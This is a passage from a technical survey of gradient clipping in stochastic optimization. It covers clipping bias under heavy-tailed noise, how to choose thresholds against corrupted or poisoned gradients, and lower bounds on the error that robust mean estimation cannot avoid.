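This has the form β² + m‖∇f(x)‖² from Ajalloeian and Stich's general theorem, with m at most ⅛, so the constant term β² produces the error floor.

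Larger batches reduce this floor only if the method averages before it clips. The average of B independent gradients has total noise σ/√B, so clipping the average gives a floor of order min(σ/√B, σ²/(Bλ)). If the method clips each gradient first, averaging reduces the variance but leaves the floor at order min(σ, σ²/λ), because every clipped gradient has the same bias. Clipping first does limit the effect of a single corrupt gradient, so the order that protects better against corruption has the larger bias on clean data. Private training also clips before averaging and has the same problem.

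### Two experiments

Koloskova and colleagues tested the theory on a quadratic function in 100 dimensions. The noise in every coordinate followed a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is strongly skewed, with most values below the mean and a few far above it. They used step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and ran the method for ten million steps. Reducing the step size led to smaller gradients without clipping, but brought no improvement with clipping thresholds of 0.1 and 1.

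In this problem σ is about 14, far above both thresholds, so the upper bound allows a floor of that order. The actual floor is much lower, since the true gradient at the resting point is roughly 0.2 when calculated from the noise distribution. With 100 independent coordinates, the length of the noise vector depends only slightly on any one of them, so clipping shortens most vectors by similar factors and their average stays close to zero. The order min(σ, σ²/λ) is a worst case for noise of a given size, and skewed noise spread over many coordinates can be much less harmful.

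The second experiment again used logistic regression on w1a, but with one random example per step, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and a million steps. Smaller step sizes again helped only without clipping, and clipped SGD did not quite reach the accuracy of ordinary SGD. The progress of the clipped runs depended mainly on ηλ, the length of a clipped step, so for the smallest values of ηλ, some of the remaining error may have come from unfinished optimization rather than bias.

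### Symmetric noise

The bias disappears at stationary points if the noise is symmetric, so that an error n is as likely as −n. The clipped versions of n and −n cancel, so the average step at a stationary point is zero for every λ. Elsewhere, the sum of the clipped versions of ∇f(x) + n and ∇f(x) − n never has a negative inner product with ∇f(x), so the average step never points uphill.

But the average step can be zero even away from the minimizer. Take f(x) = ½x², noise that is either 4 or −4 with equal probability, and λ = 1. Anywhere between −3 and 3, the clipped gradient is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the iterate moves at random within this interval. For clipped SGD to find the minimizer, the noise must also be small often enough that some clipped gradients depend on x.

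In several dimensions, clipping can also slow progress in the noisiest directions. If the true gradient is (1, 1), the noise is (10, 0) or (−10, 0) with equal probability, and λ = 1, the average clipped gradient is about (0.001, 0.1). Clipping shrinks the first component about 100 times more than the second.

Jakovetić et al., in *Nonlinear gradient mappings and stochastic optimization*, prove that clipped SGD with a fixed threshold converges to the minimizer of a strongly convex function with probability one when the noise has a symmetric probability density. This holds even if the noise has such heavy tails that every moment of order greater than one is infinite. Their result also covers methods that use only the direction of the gradient or the signs of its coordinates. Clipped SGD fails in the two-outcome example, where the noise is much milder, because the rare errors all point the same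 way. Real data can have the same problem, for instance if a small group of unusual examples consistently pulls a model in one direction.

### Noise with a hard bound

A fixed threshold λ also works if no error is longer than some length ρ < λ. Clipping then leaves every gradient at a stationary point unchanged. In the two-outcome example the longest error is 3.73, which is why the bias vanished at that threshold.

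Away from stationary points, some gradients may still be longer than λ. Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, bound the effect:

⟨∇f(x), E clip(g, λ)⟩ ≥ (1 − ρ/λ) · min(‖∇f(x)‖², λ‖∇f(x)‖)

The minimum on the right is the value for an exact gradient clipped at λ. With λ = 2ρ, the average noisy step therefore has at least half the component along the gradient that an exact clipped step would have. Mukherjee and Liu let the step size fall as 1/t^(1−θ), with θ between 0 and ½, and prove that the smallest gradient length so far then goes to zero with probability one, faster than 1/t^(θ/2). This remains true if the method adds Gaussian noise after clipping, as private training does. They also prove similar results for methods with momentum.

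A hard bound is a strong assumption. Koloskova and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise violates it, and that a single outlier in a data set can make ρ very large. A threshold above ρ may then be too high to protect much against corrupt gradients.

### A threshold that grows with the number of steps

When the noise is neither symmetric nor bounded, a larger threshold λ still reduces the bias, so increasing λ with the length of the run can remove the bias in the limit. If the variance is finite, the required growth rate follows from the four-term bound. With the best step size, the scatter and the optimization error both fall as 1/T^(1/4), and a λ proportional to T^(1/4) makes the bias term σ²/λ fall at the same rate.

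With finite variance, SGD achieves this rate on average without clipping. Clipping has a clearer advantage under heavy-tailed noise, where ordinary SGD may fail. Let σₚᵖ be a bound on E‖g − ∇f(x)‖ᵖ, where 1 < p ≤ 2. Smaller p allows heavier tails, and p = 2 corresponds to finite variance.

Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, describe what clipping does to such noise. Where the true gradient is no longer than λ/2, the bias of the clipped gradient is at most σₚᵖ/λ^(p−1), and its mean squared error is at most 1.5 σₚᵖ λ^(2−p). If p is below 2, a higher threshold therefore reduces the bias but lets in more noise. Averaging over T steps reduces the noise to about √(σₚᵖ λ^(2−p)/T). The bias and the averaged noise are equal when

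λ = σₚ T^(1/p)

and both are then σₚ/T^((p−1)/p).

Rigorous results confirm this balance. According to Nekrasova and colleagues, Sadiev and colleagues proved in 2023 that for smooth convex functions, clipped SGD achieves a gap in function value of order

LR²/T + σₚR/T^((p−1)/p)

up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability, and making the permitted probability of failure much smaller raises it only slightly. No algorithm that receives T noisy gradients can improve the second term by more than such factors, so clipping costs nothing in the rate. An accelerated version reduces the first term to order LR²/T² but has the same second term.

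When the noise has heavier tails (smaller p), reducing the error takes more steps. Once the noise term dominates, a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many steps for p = 2, 1,000 times as many for p = 1.5, and a million times as many for p = 1.2.

In a recent paper, Nekrasova and colleagues bound the tail of the noise instead of its moment, assuming that the probability of an error longer than u is at most σₚᵖ/uᵖ for every u. This assumption covers some Pareto distributions, a standard model of heavy tails, whose p-th moment is infinite. For p below 2 the rate has the same power of T as before, and for p = 2 an extra factor of about √(ln T) is unavoidable. They also allow noise that grows with the gradient, which adds an error of order 1/T^(2(p−1)/p) that matters less as the run gets longer.

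Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, considers convex functions with kinks and assumes bounds on the p-th moments of both the total and the directional noise. For p below 2, the expected error is smaller than earlier theory suggested if the noise is spread over many directions. With p = 1.5 and total noise 100 times the directional noise, the improvement is a factor of about 4.6. Liu also proves a matching lower bound. The result is consistent with earlier lower bounds because those had to cover noise concentrated in one direction. With strong convexity, the error falls as 1/T^(2(p−1)/p), the square of the rate without it.

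For non-convex functions, the same calculation can start from the general theorem on biased gradients. Balancing its three terms gives a threshold proportional to T^(1/(3p−2)) and a gradient length that falls as 1/T^((p−1)/(3p−2)), as long as the true gradients stay shorter than λ/2. The rate is again 1/T^(1/4) for p = 2, and it is 1/T^(1/5) for p = 1.5.

If λ stays fixed, heavy-tailed noise keeps the error above a floor. For smooth convex functions and λ ≥ 2√2·LR, Nekrasova and colleagues prove that the gap approaches a level of at most order Rσₚᵖ/λ^(p−1), and they give a lower bound of the same order. For p = 2, however, their upper bound is about 92,000 times their lower bound, so the bounds give the floor's scaling but hardly predict its size.

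Their lower bound uses a function whose slope is everywhere smaller than the bias from clipping. The iterate therefore drifts away from the minimizer for as long as the run continues, as it would under any constant error larger than the slope. Strong convexity prevents this drift, but an error floor remains.

They illustrate the floor with simulations on f(x) = ½x², using skewed Pareto noise with a tail exponent of 1.5. Averaged over 1,024 runs of up to a million steps, the error leveled off for each of the fixed thresholds 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, and higher thresholds gave lower floors. With a threshold that grew roughly as T^(1/1.5), the error was still falling at the longest run lengths.

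A growing threshold can be set without knowing σₚ exactly. For noise that does not depend on the gradient, Nekrasova and colleagues show that λ = λ₀T^(1/p) gives the same power of T for every positive λ₀, though a poor choice worsens the constant. The user still needs to know p, and the step size in the theorem depends on the noise level.

Some applications cannot let λ grow. In private training, the added noise has to be proportional to λ, because λ is the most that one person's record can contribute to a step. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) therefore analyze private clipped SGD with a fixed threshold under heavy-tailed noise and obtain bounds that hold with high probability. A growing threshold also allows an adversary to send longer vectors, so under corruption λ has to balance the bias on clean gradients against the adversary's influence.

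## Clipping against an adversary: the best threshold and its limits

The threshold that best balances the bias on clean gradients against the adversary's influence depends on both the noise and the corruption fraction.

### Balancing the two errors

Suppose the true gradient is shorter than λ/2, as it is near a minimizer. After clipping, a clean gradient has length at most λ, and so does any vector the adversary puts in its place. Each replacement therefore changes the clipped vector by at most 2λ, and replacing a share ε of the gradients changes their average by at most 2ελ. Clipping affects a clean gradient only if its noise is longer than λ/2, and it never removes more than the length of that noise, so its bias is at most 2σ²/λ. Together, the two errors are at most

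2ελ + 2σ²/λ

This sum is smallest at λ = σ/√ε, where it equals 4σ√ε. The table gives the values for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Threshold λ | Adversary, at most | Clipping bias, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The sum bounds the gradient error, so it can replace β in Ajalloeian and Stich's results. With μ = 1, an error of 0.4 allows a distance of 0.4 from the minimizer and a gap of 0.08 in function value.

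The user does not need to know ε precisely. A threshold that is too large or too small by a factor of k multiplies the sum by (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.25 for k = 2 and about 5 for k = 10. Since the best λ depends on the square root of ε, misjudging ε by a factor of 4 changes λ only by a factor of 2.

The bound is tighter under Huber contamination, because the uncorrupted gradients are still a fair sample. As in the previous section, clipping at threshold λ shortens a vector of length r by at most r²/(4λ). With λ = σ/(2√ε), the true gradient at a resting point near the minimizer has length at most about σ√ε, a quarter of the first bound. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 5 and the bound is 0.101.

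In a simple case that comes close to this limit, the clean noise contains an error of 10 about once in 100 answers, always in the same direction, and the adversary sends vectors of length 5 in the opposite direction. Clipping to length 5 halves the rare clean error, which shifts the average by 0.05, and the adversary shifts it by another 0.05 the same way. The next section proves that no algorithm can improve on the order σ√ε, even in one dimension.

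If the noise has only a finite p-th moment, with 1 < p ≤ 2, the clipping bias is at most 2σₚᵖ/λ^(p−1). It equals the adversary's contribution when

λ = σₚ/ε^(1/p)

and the sum is then 4σₚε^((p−1)/p). With σₚ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.86 for p = 1.5 and 1.86 for p = 1.2. These formulas are the same as for heavy-tailed noise without an adversary, except that 1/ε replaces the number of steps T. In this respect, a run of any length with 1% corruption is no better than a clean run of about 100 steps.

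### Corruption at any time

The calculation so far concerns the average gradient at one point, so it does not cover an adversary who saves its replacements for a single burst. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound for clipped SGD that holds regardless of when the replacements occur, as long as the adversary is causal and replaces at most q of the T gradients.

They assume that f is convex and L-smooth, that the minimizer lies within a known distance R of the starting point, and that the noise has a finite p-th moment. The user must also know q or an upper limit on it. For a permitted failure probability δ, let ℓ = ln(8/δ). The threshold is

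λ = max(4LR, σₚ(T/(q + ℓ))^(1/p))

and the step size starts at R/(128λ(q + ℓ)) and falls linearly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in function value at the last iterate is at most

1024LR²(q + ℓ)/T + 256σₚR((q + ℓ)/T)^((p−1)/p)

In a long run with q = εT, the bound approaches 1024LR²ε + 256σₚRε^((p−1)/p). Apart from the constant, the second term is R times the gradient error derived above. Requiring high confidence adds little to the bound. For δ = 0.001, ℓ is about 9, so it adds as much as nine corrupted gradients.

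The proof splits the error at each step into two parts. The clean error is the difference between the clipped clean gradient and the true gradient, and the replacement error is the further change that the adversary makes. The proof counts the clean error at every step, even where the algorithm never receives the clean gradient, because the full sequence of clean gradients is a fair sample. The gradients that the adversary leaves in place may not be, since it sees each clean gradient before deciding whether to replace it and could replace only those that point in a helpful direction.

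The random part of the clean errors largely cancels over the run. The clipping bias totals at most 2λ(q + ℓ) and the replacement errors total at most 2λq, so together they are at most 4λ(q + ℓ). This bound times the initial step size is R/32, so these errors cannot push the iterate far, whenever they occur. With high probability, the iterate stays within 2R of the minimizer, where the true gradient has norm at most 2LR. This is why the threshold must be at least 4LR.

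A burst is harmless here because the step size is small. In the earlier example, a burst of 100 replacements moved the iterate by 100 units because η was 1, but in the theorem the step size falls in proportion to the number of replacements the user expects.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as the second term. They give no matching lower bound for the first term, so a different method might avoid it. The first term is larger when the noise is weak (σ below 0.4LR for p = 2 and ε = 0.01). In that case the threshold has to be high because gradients far from the minimizer are large, and the adversary can exploit the high threshold throughout the run.

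The constants are very large. With L = R = σ = 1, p = 2 and ε = 0.01, the upper bound is about 36 and the lower bound about 0.018. Smoothness alone guarantees that the objective at the starting point is at most 0.5 above its minimum. The upper bound is below 0.5 only if the adversary replaces fewer than four gradients in a million, so at realistic corruption levels a user cannot use it to predict whether clipping will help.

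### The cost of high dimensions

These bounds contain the total noise σ, which can be much larger than the directional noise s. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of d directions, so that σ = s√d. When d is large, nearly every clean gradient has a length close to s√d. A threshold λ below s√d then shortens them all by about the same factor, and the average clipped gradient is roughly

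(λ/(s√d)) ∇f(x)

The adversary sends vectors of length λ in one fixed direction, which contribute ελ to the average. The iteration settles where (1 − ε)λ‖∇f(x)‖/(s√d) = ελ, so the true gradient there has length

εs√d/(1 − ε)

When λ is below s√d, changing it doesn't affect the remaining gradient, because lowering λ weakens the adversary and the clean gradients by the same factor. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the remaining gradient is then 1.01s. Raising λ above s√d increases the remaining gradient, because the corrupt gradients grow while the clean ones stay the same. At λ = σ/√ε, the best threshold in the worst-case calculation, the remaining gradient is 10.1s.

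Someone who knew the adversary's direction could take the median of the gradients' components along it, which would be off by only about 0.013s, roughly 80 times less. Robust mean estimators, covered in a later section, avoid the factor √d without knowing the direction in advance.

When the noise differs between directions, a floor based on the number of parameters, d, is too high. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies least-squares regression and measures the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. For gradient noise this ratio is σ²/s², and its square root replaces √d in the floor. If 10,000 parameters have equal noise in only 100 directions and almost none elsewhere, the remaining gradient is 0.1s instead of the 1.01s that √d gives.

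Marshall and colleagues also analyze clipping without an adversary. Once the threshold is low, lowering it further reduces the expected progress per step roughly in proportion to λ and the variance of the step roughly in proportion to λ². They prove that clipping cannot improve on SGD when the noise is Gaussian, so its only benefit in that setting would be protection against corruption.

### Clipping before or after averaging

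These calculations all assume that the method clips each gradient separately. If it clips the batch average instead, as training programs usually do, a single long corrupt gradient can set the direction of the whole step. If ε = 0.001, the adversary has a majority of the steps once the batch size reaches 693. With 1,000 examples per batch, about 63% of batches contain at least one corrupt example. The clean batches cannot bring the iterate back, because they are in the minority and their steps are at most λ long. When the method clips each example, the corrupt ones contribute only 0.001λ to the average step.

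With smaller batches, how clipping the average compares with clipping each example depends on the noise. Averaging B examples reduces the total noise to σ/√B but raises the share of corrupt batches to about Bε. These changes cancel in the worst-case formula, so the bound remains 4σ√ε as long as Bε is small. With Gaussian noise in many directions, however, clipping the average instead of each example multiplies the remaining gradient by about √B. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.001 and B = 100, it rises from 0.10s to 1.05s.

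Clipping each example's gradient requires knowing its length, which ordinary training doesn't compute. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, argue that newer ways of computing these lengths keep the extra computation acceptable. When they trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 data set, clipping each example's gradient gave better results than clipping the average gradient or not clipping at all, even after they accounted for the extra computing time.

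This method, designed for heavy-tailed noise without an adversary, clips the k-th example in a batch at σₚk^(1/p), so that the bias falls as the batch grows. Under corruption, this schedule makes sense only up to k = 1/ε, where it reaches the best threshold derived above. Beyond that, raising the threshold increases the error an adversary can cause by more than it reduces the bias.

People training large models often process a batch in several smaller parts and add up the gradients, and they usually clip only the final sum. Nobile and Grohs also tested clipping each part, which takes less computation than clipping each example. This improved the training of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters and added almost no overhead. Against an adversary, it would provide much of the protection of clipping each example. If a batch of 1,000 consists of 100 parts with ten examples each,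 and ε is again 0.001, only about 1% of the parts contain a corrupt example.

In another setting, clipping each example led to a different model from clipping the average. In *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) fine-tuned language models without computing gradients. Their method changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction and estimates the slope from the change in the loss. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, clipping each example's slope gave 82.6% to 83.0% accuracy for thresholds from 5 to 100. Clipping the batch average gave at most 81.1%, and no clipping gave 80.9%.

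The clipped model was more accurate but had a higher loss, 0.70 compared with 0.45 without clipping. This fits the analysis of clipping bias, since clipping each example's gradient leads the iteration away from the minimizer of the average loss. Gollapudi and colleagues calculate that, on average, an example whose gradient is as long as the threshold keeps 68% of its weight, and one whose gradient is ten times that length keeps 8%.

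### Thresholds taken from the data

The formulas for the best λ contain σ and ε, which the user rarely knows, and Nekrasova and colleagues note that in practice the user chooses a constant λ. A constant also cannot adapt as the gradient shrinks during a run. Merad and Gaïffas therefore set the threshold at each point to a quantile of the clean gradients' lengths there. For their main result they use the 1 − ε quantile, so a share ε of the clean gradients exceeds the threshold.

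This choice of threshold adapts to the noise. For a given σ, the quantile can be as high as ‖∇f(x)‖ + σ/√ε, which near the minimizer is about the best threshold for the worst case. Lighter tails give a lower quantile. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each of 10,000 directions and ε = 0.01, the quantile is about 102s instead of 1,000s, and the remaining gradient is 1.03s instead of 10.1s.

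Merad and Gaïffas prove that for a smooth, strongly convex f and small enough steps, the iterates converge geometrically to a limiting distribution. If the noise does not grow with the distance from the minimizer and has a finite moment of order p ≥ 2, the root-mean-square distance from x\* under this distribution is at most

6σₚε^((p−1)/p)/κ, where κ = (1 − ε)²μ − εL

Merad and Gaïffas prove a similar result for p between 1 and 2. The dependence on ε improves when the noise has more finite moments. For ε = 0.01, the factor that depends on ε is 0.1 for p = 2 and 0.03 for p = 4. But σₚ measures the length of the whole noise vector, so it generally grows as √d. Merad and Gaïffas acknowledge this weakness and suggest using quantiles along individual directions, but estimating these for every direction would take too much data and computation.

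The theorem also requires κ to be positive, so ε must be below roughly μ/L. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the theorem does not apply even at ε = 0.01. This restriction arises because the threshold rises with the gradient. At distance r from the minimizer, the true gradient can be as long as Lr, so the adversary may send vectors at least that long, while the clean gradients may pull toward the minimizer with a strength of only μr. With a constant threshold, the adversary's vectors do not get longer as the iterate moves away.

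Corruption also makes large deviations from the typical error more likely, even in the limiting distribution. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Merad and Gaïffas run N copies of the method, which take turns receiving gradients from the stream, and select the copy with the smallest median distance to the others. For a failure probability of δ, N must be at least 16 ln(1/δ), which is 74 copies when δ is 1%.

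The method has to estimate the quantile from gradients that include the corrupt ones. Merad and Gaïffas keep the lengths of the last 100 gradients and use a quantile of those lengths as the threshold. They recommend a quantile level of at most about 1 − 2ε, because the corrupt gradients may be the longest.

The experiments used artificial data in 128 dimensions with heavy-tailed noise. For linear regression, 2%, 6% or 10% of the data was corrupted. Some of the corrupt inputs were 1,000 times too large, and others had labels generated from a false set of parameters. Regression with Huber's loss, which limits the influence of extreme labels but not of extreme inputs, performed poorly. Clipping at constant thresholds of about 45, 57 and 68 gave reasonable estimates, but was slow to reach them from a distant starting point. Clipping at a rolling quantile was accurate and faster. For logistic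 regression, no method came close to the true parameters.

The best quantile levels for linear regression were surprisingly low, at 0.05 or 0.1, so the method clipped at least 90% of the gradients. Even this much clipping caused no bias at the minimizer, because the artificial noise was symmetric. Merad and Gaïffas used levels of 0.85 or more for logistic regression, where the noise is skewed because a model that is usually right produces many short gradients and a few long ones. The low levels would probably work poorly for linear regression too if the data were skewed.

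They also trained small neural networks on real data sets with 2% corruption. Ordinary SGD failed. Clipping at a constant threshold was slower than clipping at the rolling quantile and sometimes did not converge. In all these experiments the outliers came from fixed distributions, and many were extremely long, the kind clipping handles best. An adversary who sent vectors of ordinary length in a consistent direction would be a harder test.

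### Data that change over time

A method that processes a stream of data may have to follow a minimizer that moves. This makes corruption harder to handle, since a change in the data at first looks the same as an attack. *Online robust non-stationary estimation* (Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2023) gives a simple example. A noiseless stream consists of zeros followed by q values of 10. Either the mean has moved to 10 or an adversary has replaced the last q values. The stream is the same in both cases, so any method has an average error of at least 5 over those q steps in at least one of the two cases.

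One analysis of clipped SGD assumes strongly convex functions, a causal adversary, and a step size of 1/(μT^α), where α is between 0 and 1. It adds up the distance between the iterate and the current minimizer over all T steps. With larger steps, the iterate follows the minimizer more quickly but picks up more noise. If the noise has tails no heavier than Gaussian and α = ⅔, the average distance goes to zero as T grows, provided that the minimizer moves less than about T^(1/3) in total and the adversary corrupts fewer than about T^(2/3) gradients. For T = 10,000, these limits are about 22 and 460, ignoring constants.

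For heavy-tailed noise, the threshold grows as T^(α/3), and the user does not need to know σ, the amount of drift or the number of corruptions. But the guarantee is much weaker. With α = ½, it allows on the order of T^(1/4) corruptions, or about ten in 10,000 steps.

In a long run, a fixed corruption fraction exceeds both limits, but the bounds may be too pessimistic. For a quadratic function with clean gradients below the threshold, each replacement moves the iterate by at most 2ηλ, and each later step multiplies this displacement by at most 1 − ημ. The replacement therefore adds at most 2λ/μ to the total distance over the rest of the run. A corruption fraction of ε adds at most 2ελ/μ to the average distance per step, whatever the step size, which agrees with the calculation for a fixed minimizer.

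Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy tested different step sizes on artificial streams of 10,000 observations in 256 dimensions, with a threshold of 20 and every hundredth observation corrupted. The best step size grew as drift or corruption increased. In the mean-estimation test, however, they corrupted observations by replacing them with zeros, which resembles a failing sensor more than an attack.

In the experiments on real data, the best α was around ½ for a stream of electricity prices and for a stream of handwritten digits in which about 5% of the images were out of place. For MiniBooNE, a particle-physics data set whose labels change only once in the stream, a constant step size with α = 0 worked best. These experiments compare step sizes rather than thresholds, so they do not measure how much clipping contributed.

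### Poisoned training examples

The theory allows the adversary to send any vector. Someone who plants false records in a training set has less power, because the training program computes the gradient from the record and the current parameters. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, which is at most 1 in absolute value. An image of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1 therefore produces a gradient of length at most 28, which points in the direction of the image or in the opposite direction. The gradient also shrinks as the model fits the poisoned example better. In linear regression with unlimited inputs and labels, an attacker could design a record that gives any chosen gradient at one set of parameters, but could not adjust the record as the parameters change.

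Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared poisoned gradients with clean ones. They added 100 poisoned images, each a dress with a coat laid over it and labeled as a dress, to 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions. The difference in length was greater when the researchers retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients were by then short.

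Since length separates the two groups, clipping should help. Hong and colleagues tested this with differentially private SGD, which halved the loss of accuracy when an attacker flipped labels at random. It also stopped attacks that used a single poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and attackers who used several poisoned examples needed more of them to succeed. It was largely ineffective against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic. Because differentially private SGD both clips and adds noise, the results do not show how much of the protection came from clipping.

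Gollapudi and colleagues studied clipping without added noise when some training labels were wrong. Clipping each example's gradient reduced the weight of examples that were hard to fit, which made the models more robust to mislabeled and ambiguous ones. But it also made the models overconfident. And because clipping depends only on the gradient's length, it also reduces the weight of difficult examples with correct labels.

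## Lower bounds: the error no algorithm can avoid

Clipping with the best threshold leaves a gradient error of order σ√ε in the worst case. Part of this error may come from clipping itself, and a better algorithm could remove that part. Lower bounds show how much of the error comes from the corruption and remains under any algorithm.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

Most of these bounds rest on one argument, which compares two possible worlds where the clean data have different means. If the adversary can corrupt the data so that they look the same in both worlds, an algorithm gives the same answer in both, and that answer must be wrong in at least one.

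Suppose that in the first world every clean measurement is 0. In the second, a measurement is s/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (1 − ε)s², so both worlds satisfy the bound s² on the variance, but their means differ by s√ε. The adversary replaces every nonzero measurement in the second world with 0 and does nothing in the first. The algorithm then receives only zeros in both worlds, however much data it collects, so its errors in the two worlds add up to at least s√ε, and one of them is at least half of that. For s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the rare value is 10, the means are 0 and 0.1, and one error is at least 0.05.

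In a finite sample, the fraction of nonzero measurements may slightly exceed ε, and the adversary then cannot replace them all. If the rare value has a probability slightly below ε, the fraction almost never exceeds ε in a large sample, and the bound hardly changes.

Making the two worlds symmetric doubles the bound. Let the rare value be s/√ε in one world and −s/√ε in the other. The adversary again deletes it, so the data look the same in both. The means are now s√ε and −s√ε, so any estimate is off by at least s√ε in one of the worlds, which is 0.1 in the example.

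Huber's adversary cannot delete anything, but it can add the opposite value. If the genuine rare value is 10, it adds −10 equally often, and the other way round. In both worlds the data then contain 10 and −10 about 1% of the time each, and nothing indicates which of the two is genuine. For the frequencies to match exactly, the rare value must have probability ε/(1 − ε) among the clean measurements. The variance bound then determines how large the value can be, and the unavoidable error is

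s√(ε/(1 − 2ε))

which is 0.101 for s = 1 and ε = 0.01.

In one dimension, clipping achieves exactly this error when ε is small. The previous section put the remaining gradient under Huber contamination at about σ√ε, but ignored the small contribution of the true gradient to the lengths of the clipped vectors. With that contribution included, the length r of the true gradient at a resting point near the minimizer satisfies

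r ≤ (s² + r²)/(4λ) + ελ/(1 − ε)

and the best λ reduces this limit to s√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). So if the noise lies along a single direction and the user knows only its variance, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than clipping with the right threshold.

In many dimensions, the lower bound depends on which noise constant the user knows. If the user knows only the total noise σ, all of it could lie along one direction, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below order σ√ε. When the noise is known to be at most s in every direction, the lower bound is of order s√ε, which can be smaller than clipping's guarantee by a factor of √d. Later sections describe algorithms that achieve this lower bound.

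Without any limit on the noise, the error can be unbounded even for very small ε. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of distributions in which the mean itself occurs with probability ε and every other individual value has probability zero. With clean data, one can find the mean by drawing samples until a value appears twice. An adversary can erase all information about the mean by moving the repeated samples elsewhere.

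### Why lighter tails help

The adversary in these examples exploits values that are rare but extreme. A rare value v with probability ε shifts the mean by εv, so the damage depends on how large v can be. If the noise along any direction has a p-th moment of at most sₚᵖ, then εvᵖ can be at most about sₚᵖ. The largest possible v is therefore about sₚ/ε^(1/p), and the shift is

sₚε^(1−1/p)

For p = 2 this is the familiar s√ε. When p is larger, rare values must lie closer to the mean, so the adversary gains less by hiding them. For p between 1 and 2, the exponent is the same as in the clipping bounds of the previous section.

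Gaussian noise has few extreme values for an adversary to exploit. We can assess how much the adversary can still do using the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the share of samples that would have to change to turn one into the other. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) explain in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* that an adversary who can both add and delete samples can make two distributions indistinguishable if this distance is at most 2ε. It does so by making half of the changes to one distribution and half to the other. For Huber's adversary, the limit is ε/(1 − ε).

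Two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation s and means a small distance Δ apart have a total variation distance of about Δ/(2.5s). The adversary can therefore hide a difference between the means of at most order εs. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the exact constants for small ε. The unavoidable error is about 1.25εs under Huber contamination and 2.5εs if the adversary may also delete samples. In one dimension, the median achieves both. The values that Huber's adversary adds typically lie one or two standard deviations from the center, so they don't look like outliers.

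Light tails alone do not guarantee an error of order ε, because the user must also know the shape of the distribution. Moving the highest 2% of a standard Gaussian's values to zero gives one distribution, and moving the lowest 2% to zero gives another. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can make the two look the same by replacing half of the values in each one's remaining tail with values from its missing tail. The unavoidable error is then 0.048, compared with 0.025 if the user knows that the noise is Gaussian. With ε = 0.000001 and tails of 0.0002%, the ratio of these two errors rises from about two to about four.

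If the noise has tails like a Gaussian's but its distribution is otherwise unknown, the error is of order sε√(ln(1/ε)). *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) proves that the error drops to order sε if the noise is symmetric and the user knows its distribution.

The table compares these rates in units of the noise scale, ignoring constant factors.

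| What the user knows about the noise | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Finite fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| Tails like a Gaussian's | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.021 | 0.00030 |
| Gaussian | ε | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

Lighter tails help more when corruption is rare. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the error by a factor of 100 for Gaussian noise, but only by a factor of 10 if the user knows nothing beyond the variance.

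These floors exist because the corrupted data has exactly the same distribution in both worlds. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies a weaker adversary that can only delete samples, each with a probability of at most ε that may depend on the sample's value. This adversary can make the data from two Gaussian worlds look alike near the center but not far out in the tails. With enough samples, some fall far enough out to tell the two worlds apart, so the error can become arbitrarily small. But reaching an accuracy δ much smaller than ε requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as exp(cε²/δ²) for some constant c > 0.

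### From means to minimizers

The argument carries over to optimization because a wrong estimate of the average gradient leads to a wrong minimizer. Gao and colleagues prove that for convex losses on a domain of diameter D, no algorithm that learns from n samples can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

Ds√ε + Ds√(d/n)

The second term is present even without corruption. The two terms are equal at n = d/ε, which is a million samples for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. Beyond that point, more data can at most halve the sum.

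Two problems with linear losses on the interval from −D/2 to D/2 are enough to prove the first term. In the first problem, the gradient is −s/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is −s√ε·x and its minimizer is the right end of the interval. The second problem reverses the signs, so its minimizer is the left end. The adversary replaces every nonzero gradient with 0, so the algorithm receives the same input in both problems. Whatever point it returns, the excess losses in the two problems add up to Ds√ε, so at least one of them is Ds√ε/2 or more.

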